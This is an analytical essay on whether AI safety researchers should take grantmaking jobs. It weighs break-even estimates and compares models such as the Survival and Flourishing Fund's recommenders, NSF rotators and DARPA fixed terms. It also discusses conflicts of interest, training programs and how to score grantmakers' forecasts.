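A grant pays for the work of people who would otherwise be doing something else. In her September announcement, Oehlsen wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, funding one project will often take people from another. She also thought that many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider paying more to compete for the best staff. Some of the people those grantees attract will leave safety work at a company, a university or another nonprofit.

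If the recipients would have done 40% as much good in their previous work, the $3 million gain falls to $1.8 million. The table combines this adjustment with differences in the value of the research. It assumes $30 million in grants and a 20% loss from delay.

| Research lost after replacement | Break-even share | Break-even share if recipients would have done 40% as much good anyway |
|---|---|---|
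| $0.2 million | 3% | 6% |
| $0.5 million | 8% | 14% |
| $1 million | 17% | 28% |
| $3 million | 50% | 83% |
| $6 million | 100% | never worthwhile |

The adjustment would be small for Mendel if his colleague is right that many of his grantees would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. Anyone who thinks that making AI more capable is harmful would see a further benefit in an engineer leaving that work because of a grant.

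More donations would change the comparison in two opposite ways. When funders have more money than good projects, another ordinary grant achieves less, so the same research is worth more in grant dollars. If its value rose from $1 million to $3 million, the break-even share would rise from 17% to 50%. But Hazell worries that funders won't spend the available money in time. If the money for a missed grant went unused until it was too late to help, the loss would be close to 100% rather than 20%, and even a 10% share would be worth about $3 million. He adds that donors give more when they trust someone to find good projects, so a new grantmaker may increase total donations.

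### Whether more grantmakers would create more projects

David T, another commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, thought Abramovitch's ratio of about 28 AI safety workers per grantmaker looked low compared with many other fields. He gave the example of space technology, where reviewers handle 75-page applications that require specialist knowledge.

The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who replied to Abramovitch did not find the ratio very informative. The grantmaker added that even renewals can take time because grantmakers help organizations plan and hire. Abbey Chaver, for example, worked closely with the nonprofit Heron AI Security on a list of pressing security problems. Abramovitch answered that if there were one grantmaker per worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do direct work instead.

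He is right that the ratio must matter at some point. But 28 workers per grantmaker could be too few if most grants are simple renewals, or too many if each new organization needs months of help. The ratio is also an average, and a researcher who has been offered a grantmaking job needs to know how much one more grantmaker would add.

Aaron Scher's doubts about hiring more grantmakers came from considering four combinations of money and applicants:

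| | Many strong applicants | Few strong applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Little money** | Grantmakers set priorities, but the field may not need many | Grantmakers should do direct work or raise money |
| **Plenty of money** | A lowish funding bar works, though more staff could help avoid harmful grants | Grantmakers should perhaps stop hiring and do direct work, unless they can create good projects |

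Scher thinks the field is closest to the last combination. If he were considering a grantmaking job, he would want much more evidence that active grantmaking works, and he might prefer to put more money into ordinary training and recruitment programs.

Another commenter, Jay K, pointed out that even with many strong applicants, a funder can't simply lower its standards and fund everyone. Donors limit what their money may support, and even small grants add legal and administrative work. Jay K agreed that the case for more grantmakers is unclear if good applicants are scarce. He mentioned some arguable successes of active grantmaking, including many of the research organizations started by the nonprofit Convergent Research, but he didn't say how many similar attempts had failed.

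The recruiting post reports strong success with active grantmaking, mostly with founders from outside the funder's immediate networks. Muehlhauser acknowledges that founders are also scarce, but says grantmakers can find more by spending more time searching. A candidate could test that claim by asking how many searches the team has started, how many produced a founder, and how many of the resulting organizations are still doing useful work. In the earlier example, the searches needed to produce at least one good organization for every ten years spent on them. Hazell says that many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish, and advises serious candidates to ask grantmakers for them privately.

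The commenter Buhl, who has done some incubator work, thinks founding one organization is usually more effective than getting other people to found two. Conveying a vision is hard, and so is finding a talented founder who isn't already doing something equally good. The second problem can remove most of the benefit. If a grantmaker recruits two founders who each give up work 60% as valuable as their new organizations, the net gain is only 0.8 of an organization. Two founders from outside AI safety might add nearly two. A founder also usually commits to one organization for years, while a grantmaker can start another search.

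Hazell partly agrees with Buhl. He suspects that founding and scaling very ambitious organizations is even more neglected than grantmaking, and calls the choice "kind of a close call" for someone who could either start one or join a funder at a senior level. A researcher who wants to start and run a specific organization probably has better reason to ask Coefficient Giving for a grant than for a job.

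### If AI does more of the research

In May, Muehlhauser wrote that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expected AI to take over AI research and development completely within a year or two. If that happens, a researcher who leaves now gives up fewer years in which human research matters, but those years may be unusually important. Ajeya Cotra, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI systems more and more in their safety work. Someone first has to work out how far to trust those systems, because checking everything slows progress and checking too little may give them the power to take over. A researcher who is good at this problem has a strong reason to stay in research.

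Cotra suggests that people should now focus on things that future AI systems will be comparatively bad at, especially things that take a long time to set up. Her examples include physical defenses against biological threats and public familiarity with the idea of an AI treaty between the US and China. New organizations also take time to build, so her argument also gives some support to active grantmaking.

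Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to consider larger computing budgets. If more of each grant pays for AI labor instead of staff, the grant takes fewer people from other useful work, which favors grantmaking. But AI assistance could make the researcher much more productive. If it raised the value of their work from $1 million to $2 million, the break-even share would rise from 17% to 33%. AI could also take over parts of grant investigation. It is not obvious which of these effects will be larger, so a general belief that AI will soon do most research isn't a good enough reason to take the job.

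### What the researcher risks

Mendel says he was about as much of a research type as people get, working at random hours on "wacky theory math ideas." He enjoys grantmaking more than he expected, and Coefficient Giving now lists him as a Senior Program Officer for special projects on short timelines. He talks to leading researchers, reads papers and argues about AI safety at conferences, but he spends less time on technical details and doesn't expect to publish papers in the foreseeable future. This kind of work probably keeps someone's judgment about research directions up to date, but it is less likely to maintain their ability to run experiments or prove theorems, especially in a field whose methods change quickly.

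Hazell observes that a good grant leaves no public evidence of a grantmaker's ability comparable to what a paper provides for its author. This reduces the recognition that a grantmaker gets and may also make it harder to return to research, since even two years of excellent confidential memos won't help much with an application to a lab.

Becoming a grantmaker also changes a researcher's relationships. Hazell had to watch for people trying to deceive him, though this was much less of a problem than he expected. People may take a grantmaker's carelessly worded email more seriously than intended, and a former researcher may have to turn down friends. Hazell found refusals especially hard when the real reason was a lack of staff time rather than a weak proposal. Grantmakers also sometimes have to reject work they believe in because their donors don't want to support it.

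The money can disappear. When FTX collapsed in 2022, its foundation had promised grants to hundreds of people, who then didn't know whether they would receive or keep the money. Some of the staff who had run Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants had left to join that foundation. A forum commenter later recalled that many people had quit well-paid jobs to start safety organizations while FTX money was plentiful, and then faced a much higher funding bar. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career decisions that were hard to reverse.

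The present boom depends heavily on the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, but a high share price today doesn't guarantee donations later. One participant in the discussion that Chen published reported that Claude gave a 10% chance of a drastic fall in the leading AI companies' value within two years, and said their own guess would be higher, if anything. Another suggested that a crash might matter less for safety because funding would be worth much less in that world, but that wouldn't help a grantmaker who had lost their job. Researchers at AI companies or grant-funded nonprofits already face much the same risk, but a tenured professor would give up job security by becoming a grantmaker.

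### Grantmakers who returned to research

Cotra is the best-documented case. She worked at Open Philanthropy for more than six years, mostly writing long reports about AI, before making a grant. After the FTX collapse, she made 50 grants in about six weeks. She liked some parts of the work but couldn't examine any project in depth. Later, when she ran the technical program, she wanted to understand each research direction well enough to answer its critics. That could take months, during which no money would go out.

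She compromised by judging renewals and familiar applicants fairly quickly, often on their track records, while developing a detailed call for proposals for tests of AI agents, which led to $25 million in grants. She was pretty happy with the result, but acknowledged that a skeptic could say she should have spent less effort and funded twice as much across ten areas. This trade-off is difficult for a researcher, because the depth that makes them better than a generalist also reduces the number of grants they can make.

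Her job was harder because Holden Karnofsky, the manager she used to argue with about her research, had left, and the remaining leaders had less time and less background in AI. She hired people to help but struggled with perfectionism, and suspected that she might have processed some grants faster alone. After a four-month sabbatical, she spent most of 2025 advising Oehlsen. She then did a work trial at METR, a research organization that measures how close AI systems are to dangerous capabilities. She took a job there, but never said that grantmaking was less valuable than research.

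Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took leave in 2023 to explore direct work on AI safety. He worried that transformative AI might arrive within the decade and thought he might be more useful outside grantmaking. He later joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, as a visiting scholar, and explained that his work no longer involved much grantmaking. Some readers had expected him to achieve more by running Open Philanthropy. His choice differed from a typical researcher's because he was leaving the top of an organization he had helped build.

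Other departures, including Dewey's and Olsson's, provide less information. Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 because he thought it might be the best place for him to help with the transition to advanced AI, but he had been a researcher at Open Philanthropy, not a grantmaker. These cases are too few to show how often grantmakers regret switching. Cotra's return shows that a person with an established reputation can return to research after a couple of years, though someone who leaves before publishing much may find it harder.

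### Questions to answer before accepting

A researcher with an offer can get much better numbers than an outsider can, because the funder knows who else applied and what its recent hires have done. These questions should settle most of the calculation:

- **Who would get the job otherwise?** In the 2025 round, Mendel invited applicants to say on the form if they would withdraw should the team find enough other good people, and promised to tell them if it did. If the runner-up is nearly as good, most of the gain disappears.
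- **Which grants would wait, or never happen?** The funder can describe a recent hire's first year, including how much of the money went to renewals. It should also be able to name proposals now in the queue that nobody has time to investigate.
- **What would happen to the current research?** A colleague may be able to finish the project, or it may simply end. The researcher should also ask who would supervise any junior staff and how much worse their work would become.
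- **Where would the new grantees come from?** Funding capable people from other fields adds more than moving them between safety organizations.
- **How much depth does the job allow?** Someone who needs months to reach a view should ask whether the team would accept fewer grants in return for better ones, and should meet the manager who would decide.
- **Is there an organization the researcher would rather found?** If so, they should compare the job with founding it as well as with their present work.
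- **How would they get back?** Their employer might agree to a leave of absence, or they might keep a small research project going. They should also ask how long the funder could pay them if donations fell sharply.
- **What result would make them leave?** After a year, they could list the grants that depended on them and ask a researcher they trust whether those grants were worth more than the work they gave up.

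## Using researchers' judgment part-time or for a fixed term

Many researchers who don't want to leave research would still like to help give money away. The critic who sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten possible hires wrote, in a comment on *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, that many of them would be interested in regranting, in which a funder gives someone a budget to distribute as they see fit. Funders can also borrow a researcher's judgment in other ways:

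| Arrangement | Researcher's time | Authority | Grants it suits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Hours per proposal | Advice only | Proposals that raise a hard technical question | The reviewer doesn't know what else the money could do |
| Part-time fund management or regranting | Around ten hours a week | A vote on grants, or a small budget | Small grants in a familiar area | People drift away, and urgent applications wait |
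| One round as a recommender | Part of a month or two | Strong influence over millions of dollars | Known groups that have applied | Each application gets little time, and nobody follows up |
| Secondment, a temporary move to the funder | One or two years, full-time | The same as a permanent grantmaker | Almost any, including new programs | Research stops, and the funder loses the person's knowledge when they leave |

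### Outside reviewers and part-time managers

In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, David T called part-time outside reviewers the standard way for funders to remove bottlenecks, and wondered how much effective altruist organizations use them. *Learning by Seconding*, by Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, reports that the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research outside medicine, relies on about 40,000 such reviewers. The NSF's own program directors still run the reviews and have discretion over what to fund.

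A reviewer can tell a grantmaker whether a proposed experiment could answer the question it is meant to address. But someone has to find the reviewer, explain what the funder wants to know and interpret the answer. That effort is worthwhile for a $5 million research agenda but probably not for a $20,000 computing bill. Outside review also helps little with active grantmaking, because that work starts before anyone has written a proposal.

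Part-time fund managers make grant decisions as well as giving advice. The Long-Term Future Fund has relied heavily on them, and its team in early 2021 included the AI researcher Adam Gleave. The fund's *May 2021* report lists 27 grants since the previous November, worth $1.65 million, or an average of about $61,000. Grants of that size suit people with a few hours a week, because a bad one wastes little money and the manager may already know the area.

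Part-timers seem fairly easy to find. One person familiar with the fund's hiring has argued that many qualified people will advise grantmakers or do grantmaking themselves for about ten hours a week, while very few want to do it full-time. But a fund has to assess a part-timer's judgment as carefully as a full-timer's, and it gets only about a quarter of the hours in return. Part-timers also seem to leave sooner.

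Suppose it takes existing staff 100 hours to find, assess and train each recruit:

| Commitment | Hours of grantmaking | Staff hours spent on the recruit per 100 hours of grantmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time for three years | 5,400 | 2 |
| Ten hours a week for three years | 1,350 | 7 |
| Ten hours a week for 18 months | 675 | 15 |
| One round of 80 hours | 80 | 125 |

These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that hiring someone for ten hours a week is still well worthwhile for the fund, while a single round doesn't justify a full hiring process. A funder that wants people for one round therefore has to choose those whose judgment it already trusts.

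Funders could also assess people by having them do the work. Peter Slattery, the commenter who proposed headhunting superforecasters, also suggested that people start with very small grants or part-time grantmaking, and that funders gradually give the best of them larger budgets. He thought Coefficient Giving could suggest this route to applicants who narrowly missed a job. It would be slow, because in its 2018 trial the funder usually needed about two months of full-time work to judge whether someone was a good fit, which would take about eight months at ten hours a week.

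Funders could also hire experienced staff from ordinary foundations to check budgets and management, and leave the technical questions to part-time advisers. Coefficient Giving already splits the work on some large grants between a generalist and a specialist, and an outside researcher could presumably do the specialist's part. The researcher would still lose a quarter of the working week, and perhaps more if calls from applicants interrupt the rest.

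### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund engages recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund assembles a new group of recommenders for each round. The organizers draw up a list of candidates with the round's donor, Jaan Tallinn, and invite people from it. For the main round in 2026, they planned to have twelve recommenders. Six would work on a general track with $10 million to $20 million, and three each on a freedom track and a fairness track, with $2 million to $4 million per track. Separate groups would judge applications on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

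Applicants normally have to convince a "speculator" first, a trusted person with their own budget who approves grants all year round. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval. A speculation grant also guarantees that the recommenders will consider the application for a larger award. Speculators do roughly what the researchers on the critic's list said they would like to do.

Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant, but they choose which ones to evaluate fully. They then estimate how much good successive amounts of money would do, and revise these estimates after discussing them together. For example, a recommender might rate a small group's first $100,000 very highly and its next $400,000 much lower. Tallinn makes similar estimates for how much money each recommender should direct, and software combines his estimates with theirs.

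In an earlier round, which allocated $9.6 million, the software simulated the recommenders taking turns, each assigning $1,000 at a time to whatever they rated highest. One recommender described four meetings that each lasted hours, plus many more hours of reading, research and calls with applicants. The recommender felt this was a lot of time, but far too little for the sums involved.

This method favors projects that excite at least one person over projects that everybody finds acceptable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, a research organization, from the freedom track and only $12,000 from the main track. Recommenders can publicly disendorse an award, and at least one did so for two of the 88 awards listed.

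Tallinn keeps the final say. Recommendations in the 2025 round totaled $34.33 million, more than the $10 million to $20 million the fund had planned for. The three people on the freedom track accounted for $13.99 million, an average of $4.7 million each, while the three on the fairness track accounted for $0.6 million each. The gap presumably reflects both how much Tallinn chose to defer to each person and how much each found worth funding.

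Other donors can use the same judgments without recruiting anyone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends funding beyond what Tallinn would pay for.

The process is slow for applicants, since a round takes six to eight months. An organization that applies again will also probably face different recommenders with different opinions, none of whom will have watched how it spent the last grant.

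### Whether temporary recommenders disprove the shortage

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Scott Alexander as a main-track recommender. He had this system in mind when he questioned Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers. He argued that if temporary recruits can allocate millions well, the work must be easy, and if they can't, the fund is doing harm.

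In his reply, Luke Muehlhauser cited queues, the funding bar, private information and the extra time that active grantmaking takes. He added that outsiders hear about grants late, so they may think an organization is short of money when Coefficient Giving has just approved a huge grant to it. He also wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same decisions as the recommenders.

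Judging from the fund's published awards, the two men seem to have had decisions of very different sizes in mind. Alexander later named five groups that he said could each use another $10 million. In the round he took part in, those five received $2.2 million in total. Another $50 million for them would have exceeded the fund's whole 2025 round, in which the largest listed award was about $2 million. Recommenders are experienced at deciding quickly whether a known group should get a few hundred thousand dollars. A $10 million grant might double an organization's size, so its managers and plans would take longer to assess.

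Alexander also considers only two possibilities, "works and is easy" or harmful, and leaves out a third, that recommenders do moderately well at a fairly hard job. Neither he nor Muehlhauser gave evidence about how the fund's past grants turned out.

But part of Muehlhauser's reply supports Alexander. When a renewal waits in a queue, or no one has had time to check an organization's new use for money, the missing work is the kind that recommenders do. Coefficient Giving could hire a dozen researchers for two months a year to clear the queue, and its permanent staff could spend the time they saved looking for founders. It would have to brief the researchers and let them see some confidential information, but that seems easier than recruiting even a few more full-time grantmakers.

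### Professors on loan to the National Science Foundation

Public science funders have borrowed researchers for much longer. Since Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act in 1970, the NSF has employed academics as temporary program directors, known as rotators, who organize the review of proposals, manage budgets and make funding decisions. Assignments last up to two years and can be extended by two more, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA case study* (2022). Middleton's *Stepping into NSF* reports that rotators made up about 15% of the agency's workforce in 2015 and less than 1% at other US research agencies.

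Most rotators give up research for a while. Interviews by Kolympiris and colleagues suggested that the job largely comes at the expense of the person's own research output, at least in the short term. But the rotators in their study were already publishing less than their departmental colleagues before they left. They averaged about 9 articles in the previous five years, compared with 23 for their colleagues, though earlier in their careers they had published slightly more. They may have been winding down projects before the move, or the job may attract people whose research has already slowed. In the second case, science loses less than their earlier records would suggest.

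The study mainly asked whether rotators' colleagues raise more money from the NSF after the rotator comes back. It covered scientists who had received nothing from the agency in the five years before the rotation, and compared them with similar scientists in similar departments that had no rotator. The strictest version of this matching left 431 people. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design:

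effect = (after − before, for rotators' colleagues) − (after − before, for the comparison group)

Over the next five years, rotators' colleagues raised an average of $201,505 each, compared with $69,169 in the comparison group. The researchers estimated the effect of having a rotator at about $138,000. Because everyone's "before" figure was zero, the estimate simply compares the two groups afterward, so it depends heavily on how well they were matched. A separate check on all faculty members, including those with earlier grants, found no sign that the two groups had been trending differently beforehand.

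The gain was largest two to three years after the rotator's return. It was also larger when the rotator had been at the university longer or worked on similar topics. The researchers interviewed ten previously unfunded colleagues, and six said the rotator had given them valuable help, for instance by commenting on drafts and pointing out suitable programs.

Favoritism at the NSF could produce the same pattern. The researchers doubt it, partly because colleagues who already had NSF grants did not benefit. Also, grants made to rotators' colleagues in 2009 led to about as many publications and citations as other grants. However, the researchers report that having a rotator did not increase the number of grants, and that grants in their sample were no larger than the agency's average. These findings are hard to reconcile with colleagues raising almost three times as much as the comparison group,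 unless that group's grants were unusually small.

In *The value of insiders as mentors*, Hoenen and Kolympiris found a somewhat larger effect on newly hired assistant professors. Those in a department with a returning rotator raised about $200,000 more, nearly half the size of an average first NSF grant. The researchers compared them with people the same department hired at other times, people with the same doctoral adviser, and new hires in comparable departments at the same university. The advantage appeared within two years and then faded, which fits the idea that inside knowledge of a funder goes out of date. It came from small and medium-sized grants, not large ones. Two researchers worked on both studies, and an NSF grant paid for part of the work.

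An AI safety lab that lent a researcher to a funder might therefore benefit by writing better proposals. The benefit to the field could be greater than at the NSF, which has a limited budget and funds only about 12,000 of 40,000 proposals a year, so one department's gain is probably mostly another's loss. If AI safety funders really have more money than good proposals, better proposals would increase the total amount of good work funded. But those funders want ambitious projects, and the NSF rotators seem to have steered their junior colleagues toward less risky ones.

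The home institution can also provide financial support. *Rotator Study* (Freyman, 2022) reports that when the NSF asked but didn't require universities to pay 15% of a rotator's salary and benefits, only half of assignments included a contribution. In 2017 the NSF began requiring a 10% contribution unless it granted a waiver, and by 2020, 90% of assignments included one. Excluding living allowances and travel for their own research, rotators cost more than comparable permanent staff before 2019 and less from 2019 on. A small AI safety nonprofit would probably find it harder than a university to pay someone who was working elsewhere.

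None of these studies tests whether rotators choose better research than permanent staff do, which is what a funder would most like to know. The GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, noted in 2018 that the two groups work together, which makes the rotators' contribution hard to evaluate. The NSF itself has had doubts about using rotators in its top posts. Ambrose (2016) reported in *NSF Reviewing Use of Rotating Scientists, May Seek New Hiring Authorities* that the NSF might ask Congress for new hiring powers to rely less on them for executive jobs.

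Rotators are also easy to lose, because most have another job to return to. In April 2025, *‘Handcuffed’: NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* (Harvey and Hiar) reported that a travel freeze was keeping National Science Foundation (NSF) staff from some of their basic duties and might push rotators to leave. Federal cost-cutting reportedly eliminated most rotator posts, although the NSF's *Rotator Program* still invites scientists to apply.

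### Fixed terms at DARPA

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, recruits program managers from universities, companies and other parts of government for limited terms, usually three to five years. The turnover brings in new ideas, and managers who know when they will leave have a reason to move quickly. A new manager can also end a predecessor's program without admitting a personal mistake.

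DARPA's managers design programs and look for people to carry them out, so their work is closer to active grantmaking than a recommender's is. A term of two years or more gives someone time to identify a gap, find a founder and see the organization through its first months. It may also appeal to researchers who fear losing touch with their field. A two-year term that began in early 2027 would cover the first large sales of Anthropic shares.

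Some grants would outlast the grantmaker's term, though. Epoch AI's $68 million covers three years, so someone on a two-year term could recommend a grant like that and leave before anyone decided whether to renew it. A funder would need permanent staff who know each project well enough to take over. It would also have to keep recruiting, which is a serious drawback for funders that already struggle to fill posts.

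### Conflicts of interest

Researchers who return to research after making grants may have rejected an application from their next employer, or funded a friend who will later review their papers. The NSF has strict rules to limit such conflicts of interest. Its rotators, who are researchers on temporary assignment, can't apply for NSF grants while they work there or handle proposals from recent collaborators. They also face limits on applying for grants elsewhere, and some restrictions continue after they leave.

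In a field as small as AI safety, equally strict rules could disqualify the best-informed people from many decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used a lighter rule in the $9.6 million round. Recommenders declared their conflicts, and those with a conflict could answer questions about the organization but couldn't otherwise join the discussion or allocate money to the organization.

Such a rule works less well when one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a project funded. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who help lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, were both main-track recommenders in 2025. The institute got $1,607,000, mostly as a pledge to match other donations. All but $46,000 came from the freedom track, which is consistent with the two men staying out of the decision. But even when a recommender steps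 aside, the other recommenders know where they work and may share many of their views.

The same feature protects applicants from their rivals. On a panel that averages scores, a researcher who thinks a competing agenda is worthless can block its funding with a very low mark. Under the fund's method, that researcher can mostly only decline to support it. A funder that uses this method should therefore worry more about favoritism toward friends, while one that averages scores should worry more about hostility toward rivals. Rules about employers and co-authors catch some of the favoritism but very little of the hostility, since rivals have often never worked together.

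Six of the fund's twelve recommenders stayed anonymous in 2024, and three of twelve did in 2025. Anonymity makes it easier for recommenders to turn down a colleague's project, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for conflicts of interest in the projects that got money.

Applicants might not want someone working on the same idea to read their proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may show an application to anyone it enlists to evaluate it, which could include such a person. Many journals let authors name people who shouldn't review their papers, and funders could let applicants do the same.

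## Training new grantmakers and checking their decisions

New grantmakers have very little to study, whereas new safety researchers can read thousands of published papers and get reviewers' criticism of their own. In *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven*, three people at a writing residency discuss why outsiders find grantmaking so hard to learn, and one says that "grantmaker reasoning lives in Google Docs." Another thinks funders would readily show those documents to a trainee but don't want journalists searching through them. Outsiders mostly see calls for proposals, which describe what a funder hopes to receive but not why it chose one application over another.

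Grantmakers also wait years to find out whether their decisions were right. MATS, for example, started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. In March 2025, about a decade after Open Philanthropy started, Berger wrote that its early grants were now old enough to show material signs of impact.

Grantmakers learn even less from the projects they reject. Some of those projects end for lack of money, which doesn't show they were bad ideas, and others go ahead with funding from elsewhere. A grantmaker with a long queue of applications has little reason to check what happened to rejected projects, so one who is too cautious may never realize it.

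### Learning on the job

Most AI safety grantmakers probably learned the job by investigating real grants under someone more experienced. 80,000 Hours knows of few formal training programs and quotes Ollie Rodriguez, formerly of Longview Philanthropy, who calls grantmaking "more like a skill than a path." The new grantmaker talks to an applicant, drafts a recommendation and defends it to a senior colleague before any money goes out.

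Much of what people learn this way is practical. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for whatever might make him say no the fastest, so that he doesn't keep weak applicants hoping. Other grantmakers had tried to warn a grantee about poor performance, but the grantee was still shocked when the grant wasn't renewed. A newcomer who listens to such a conversation can notice how vague the warning sounds, which would be hard to learn from a manual.

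The experience of Luke Muehlhauser's early-career hires suggests that an apprenticeship can make someone productive fairly quickly, if a manager has time for it. But apprentices find out much sooner whether their manager liked a recommendation (perhaps within a week) than whether the grant worked (perhaps after three years), so they will mostly learn the manager's preferences.

A funder could correct for this by training people on old cases. Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A trainee could read an old investigation with the decision and later events removed, write a recommendation, and then find out how the project went. Ten cases might take two weeks. Obscure cases would work best, because people in the field already know how well-known projects like MATS turned out. The cases should also include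 projects the funder rejected.

People who don't work for a funder can do a weaker version of the same exercise. 80,000 Hours suggests reading the payout reports of Effective Altruism Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, and working out what they would ask before renewing a grant. It also recommends publishing informal evaluations of organizations, partly because a hiring manager might notice them.

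### Placements through MATS and Astra

By late 2026, people could also train with Coefficient Giving's staff through two fellowships. One, a placement at MATS, is for junior grantmakers on the technical AI safety team. Fellows investigate grants with a mentor and help process incoming proposals. They also interview outside experts about possible new projects, write up how important, neglected and tractable each one is, and pitch neglected work to people who might do it. Their tasks depend on the team's needs and their own strengths, including how comfortable they are in public. They get about as much freedom as a newly hired grantmaker.

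Two of the four mentors, Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau, used to do safety research. The other two, Lucas Le Merlus Schmuck, who worked at the consultancy Bain, and Ben Bateman, who spent six years at GiveWell, know more about running organizations. The team selects fellows for clear communication, critical thinking, good judgment, initiative and pragmatism. It also looks for a technical background, such as co-authored papers, a relevant degree or a job at a safety organization, though this matters slightly less for generalists. People who have never made a grant can therefore apply, but the team has to recognize good judgment in them before training them.

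The Astra Fellowship takes place at Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley. Its strategy and governance program runs for five months, from September 2026 to February 2027, with more than 25 mentors from organizations such as Coefficient Giving. Constellation lists six Coefficient Giving staff as mentors: Mendel, Nadeau, Nick Gabrieli, Tanae Rao, Kasey Shibayama, and Michael Townsend. Julian Hazell, now at Astralis, is also a mentor. Most fellows work on a topic from their mentor's research priorities, so a placement with a grantmaker doesn't necessarily involve making grants.

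Neither fellowship has yet shown that it produces grantmakers. More than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, but Constellation doesn't say how many of them make grants, and the current fellows haven't finished. MATS, in describing its placement, names no one who went on to a grantmaking job. It would be useful to know how many fellows received an offer and how their first year compared with that of people hired directly.

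The timing is also tight. A fellow who finishes Astra in February 2027 and then enters an ordinary three-month hiring round would get an offer in May, just as Anthropic's employees become free to sell most of their shares. To hire that person sooner, a funder would need to make an offer based on their work in the fellowship. The funder's staff would have watched them work for five months, which is better evidence than any work test provides.

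Both programs also depend on the same people. The time Mendel and Nadeau spend with fellows leaves them less time for grants and for training new employees, so the fellowships do little to relieve the shortage of managers.

### Proposals for a fellowship, a course and a ladder

The Inkhaven group wanted a separate fellowship for grantmakers. The participant called Adam argued that the field already had plenty of fellowships in policy research, which people can learn elsewhere. He said a friend at university had earned more from Open Philanthropy's work trials than from his job, and he thought the trials mainly tested cultural fit. A fellowship could also teach people, by having them read internal documents, help a mentor with daily work and learn to write calls for proposals.

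The MATS placement already offers most of this on a small scale. But if people learn to make grants largely by joining a culture, as Adam believes, fellows will also pick up their host's blind spots. That would disappoint people like Sophie Kim, who want grantmakers to disagree with the largest funder. A program could reduce the problem by sending each fellow to two or three funders, where they would see colleagues judge similar proposals differently.

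Kim has been working on an introductory course, AI Safety Grantmaking Fundamentals. In the July 2026 post *What's wrong with grantmaking*, Kim linked it to BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs online courses about AI. Kim was still recruiting grantmakers to develop the curriculum at that point, and the course doesn't appear to have opened by early December. It could reach far more people than an apprenticeship and teach them how to read a budget or question a reference. To teach judgment, it would need realistic cases, and funders would have to provide disguised versions of some of their own.

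Kim also thinks funders should divide the job into parts. An applicant now usually has to notice what the field needs, design a project and volunteer to run it, and a grantmaker has to judge all three at once. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, separates these tasks by paying $1,000 for an idea it publishes and $10,000 for a full proposal, even if the writer doesn't want to lead the project, and then helping to find a leader. Someone who wants to practice strategic judgment can therefore get an outside verdict without working at a funder. But the verdict covers only whether the idea is worth publishing, and a good idea can still fail under the wrong founder.

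Peter Slattery suggested that people work up from tiny grants to larger budgets, and gave BlueDot's rapid grants as an example of the first step. According to BlueDot's *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*, these grants go up to $10,000, mostly support work already in progress by members of its community, and take about five working days to decide. Slattery wanted Coefficient Giving to run a similar program, open to more people and advertised as a path to a full-time job.

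Giving 30 beginners $50,000 each to grant would take $1.5 million, or 0.15% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026. Deciding whom to promote would be harder than funding them. A beginner who makes ten grants of $5,000 produces only ten results to judge, and grants that small don't require anyone to assess a board or persuade a founder to leave a job. Starting people on small grants and promoting them to larger ones would give them practice and expose the careless ones, but the results probably wouldn't be enough to rank the rest.

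### Scoring written forecasts

Grantmakers can get some feedback before the final results arrive by writing down what they expect to happen. Open Philanthropy gave its investigators an optional place to do this in their grant write-ups. One investigator, for example, gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. When a grant came up for renewal, the investigator marked each prediction true or false.

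*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyzed the results across all the funder's causes. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score, and staff had marked 743 of them true or false.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Prieto found that the staff as a whole were reasonably well calibrated, except when they were more than 90% confident. Only slightly more than half of those predictions came true, but there were just eight of them. Events with an average forecast of 6% happened 12% of the time. Charles Dillon, commenting on Prieto's *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), the forum version of the study, noticed that small errors in several ranges were all in the direction of overconfidence. Prieto then fitted a line to the calibration curve, which would have a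 slope of 1 if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated. The 95% confidence interval for the slope was 0.772 to 0.996, entirely below 1, which supports Dillon's observation.

Calibration is only part of accuracy. If half of all events happen, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and tells you nothing. The Brier score takes both parts into account:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

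Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff averaged 0.217. Statisticians can split the score into three parts, which come out roughly like this:

0.217 ≈ 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004

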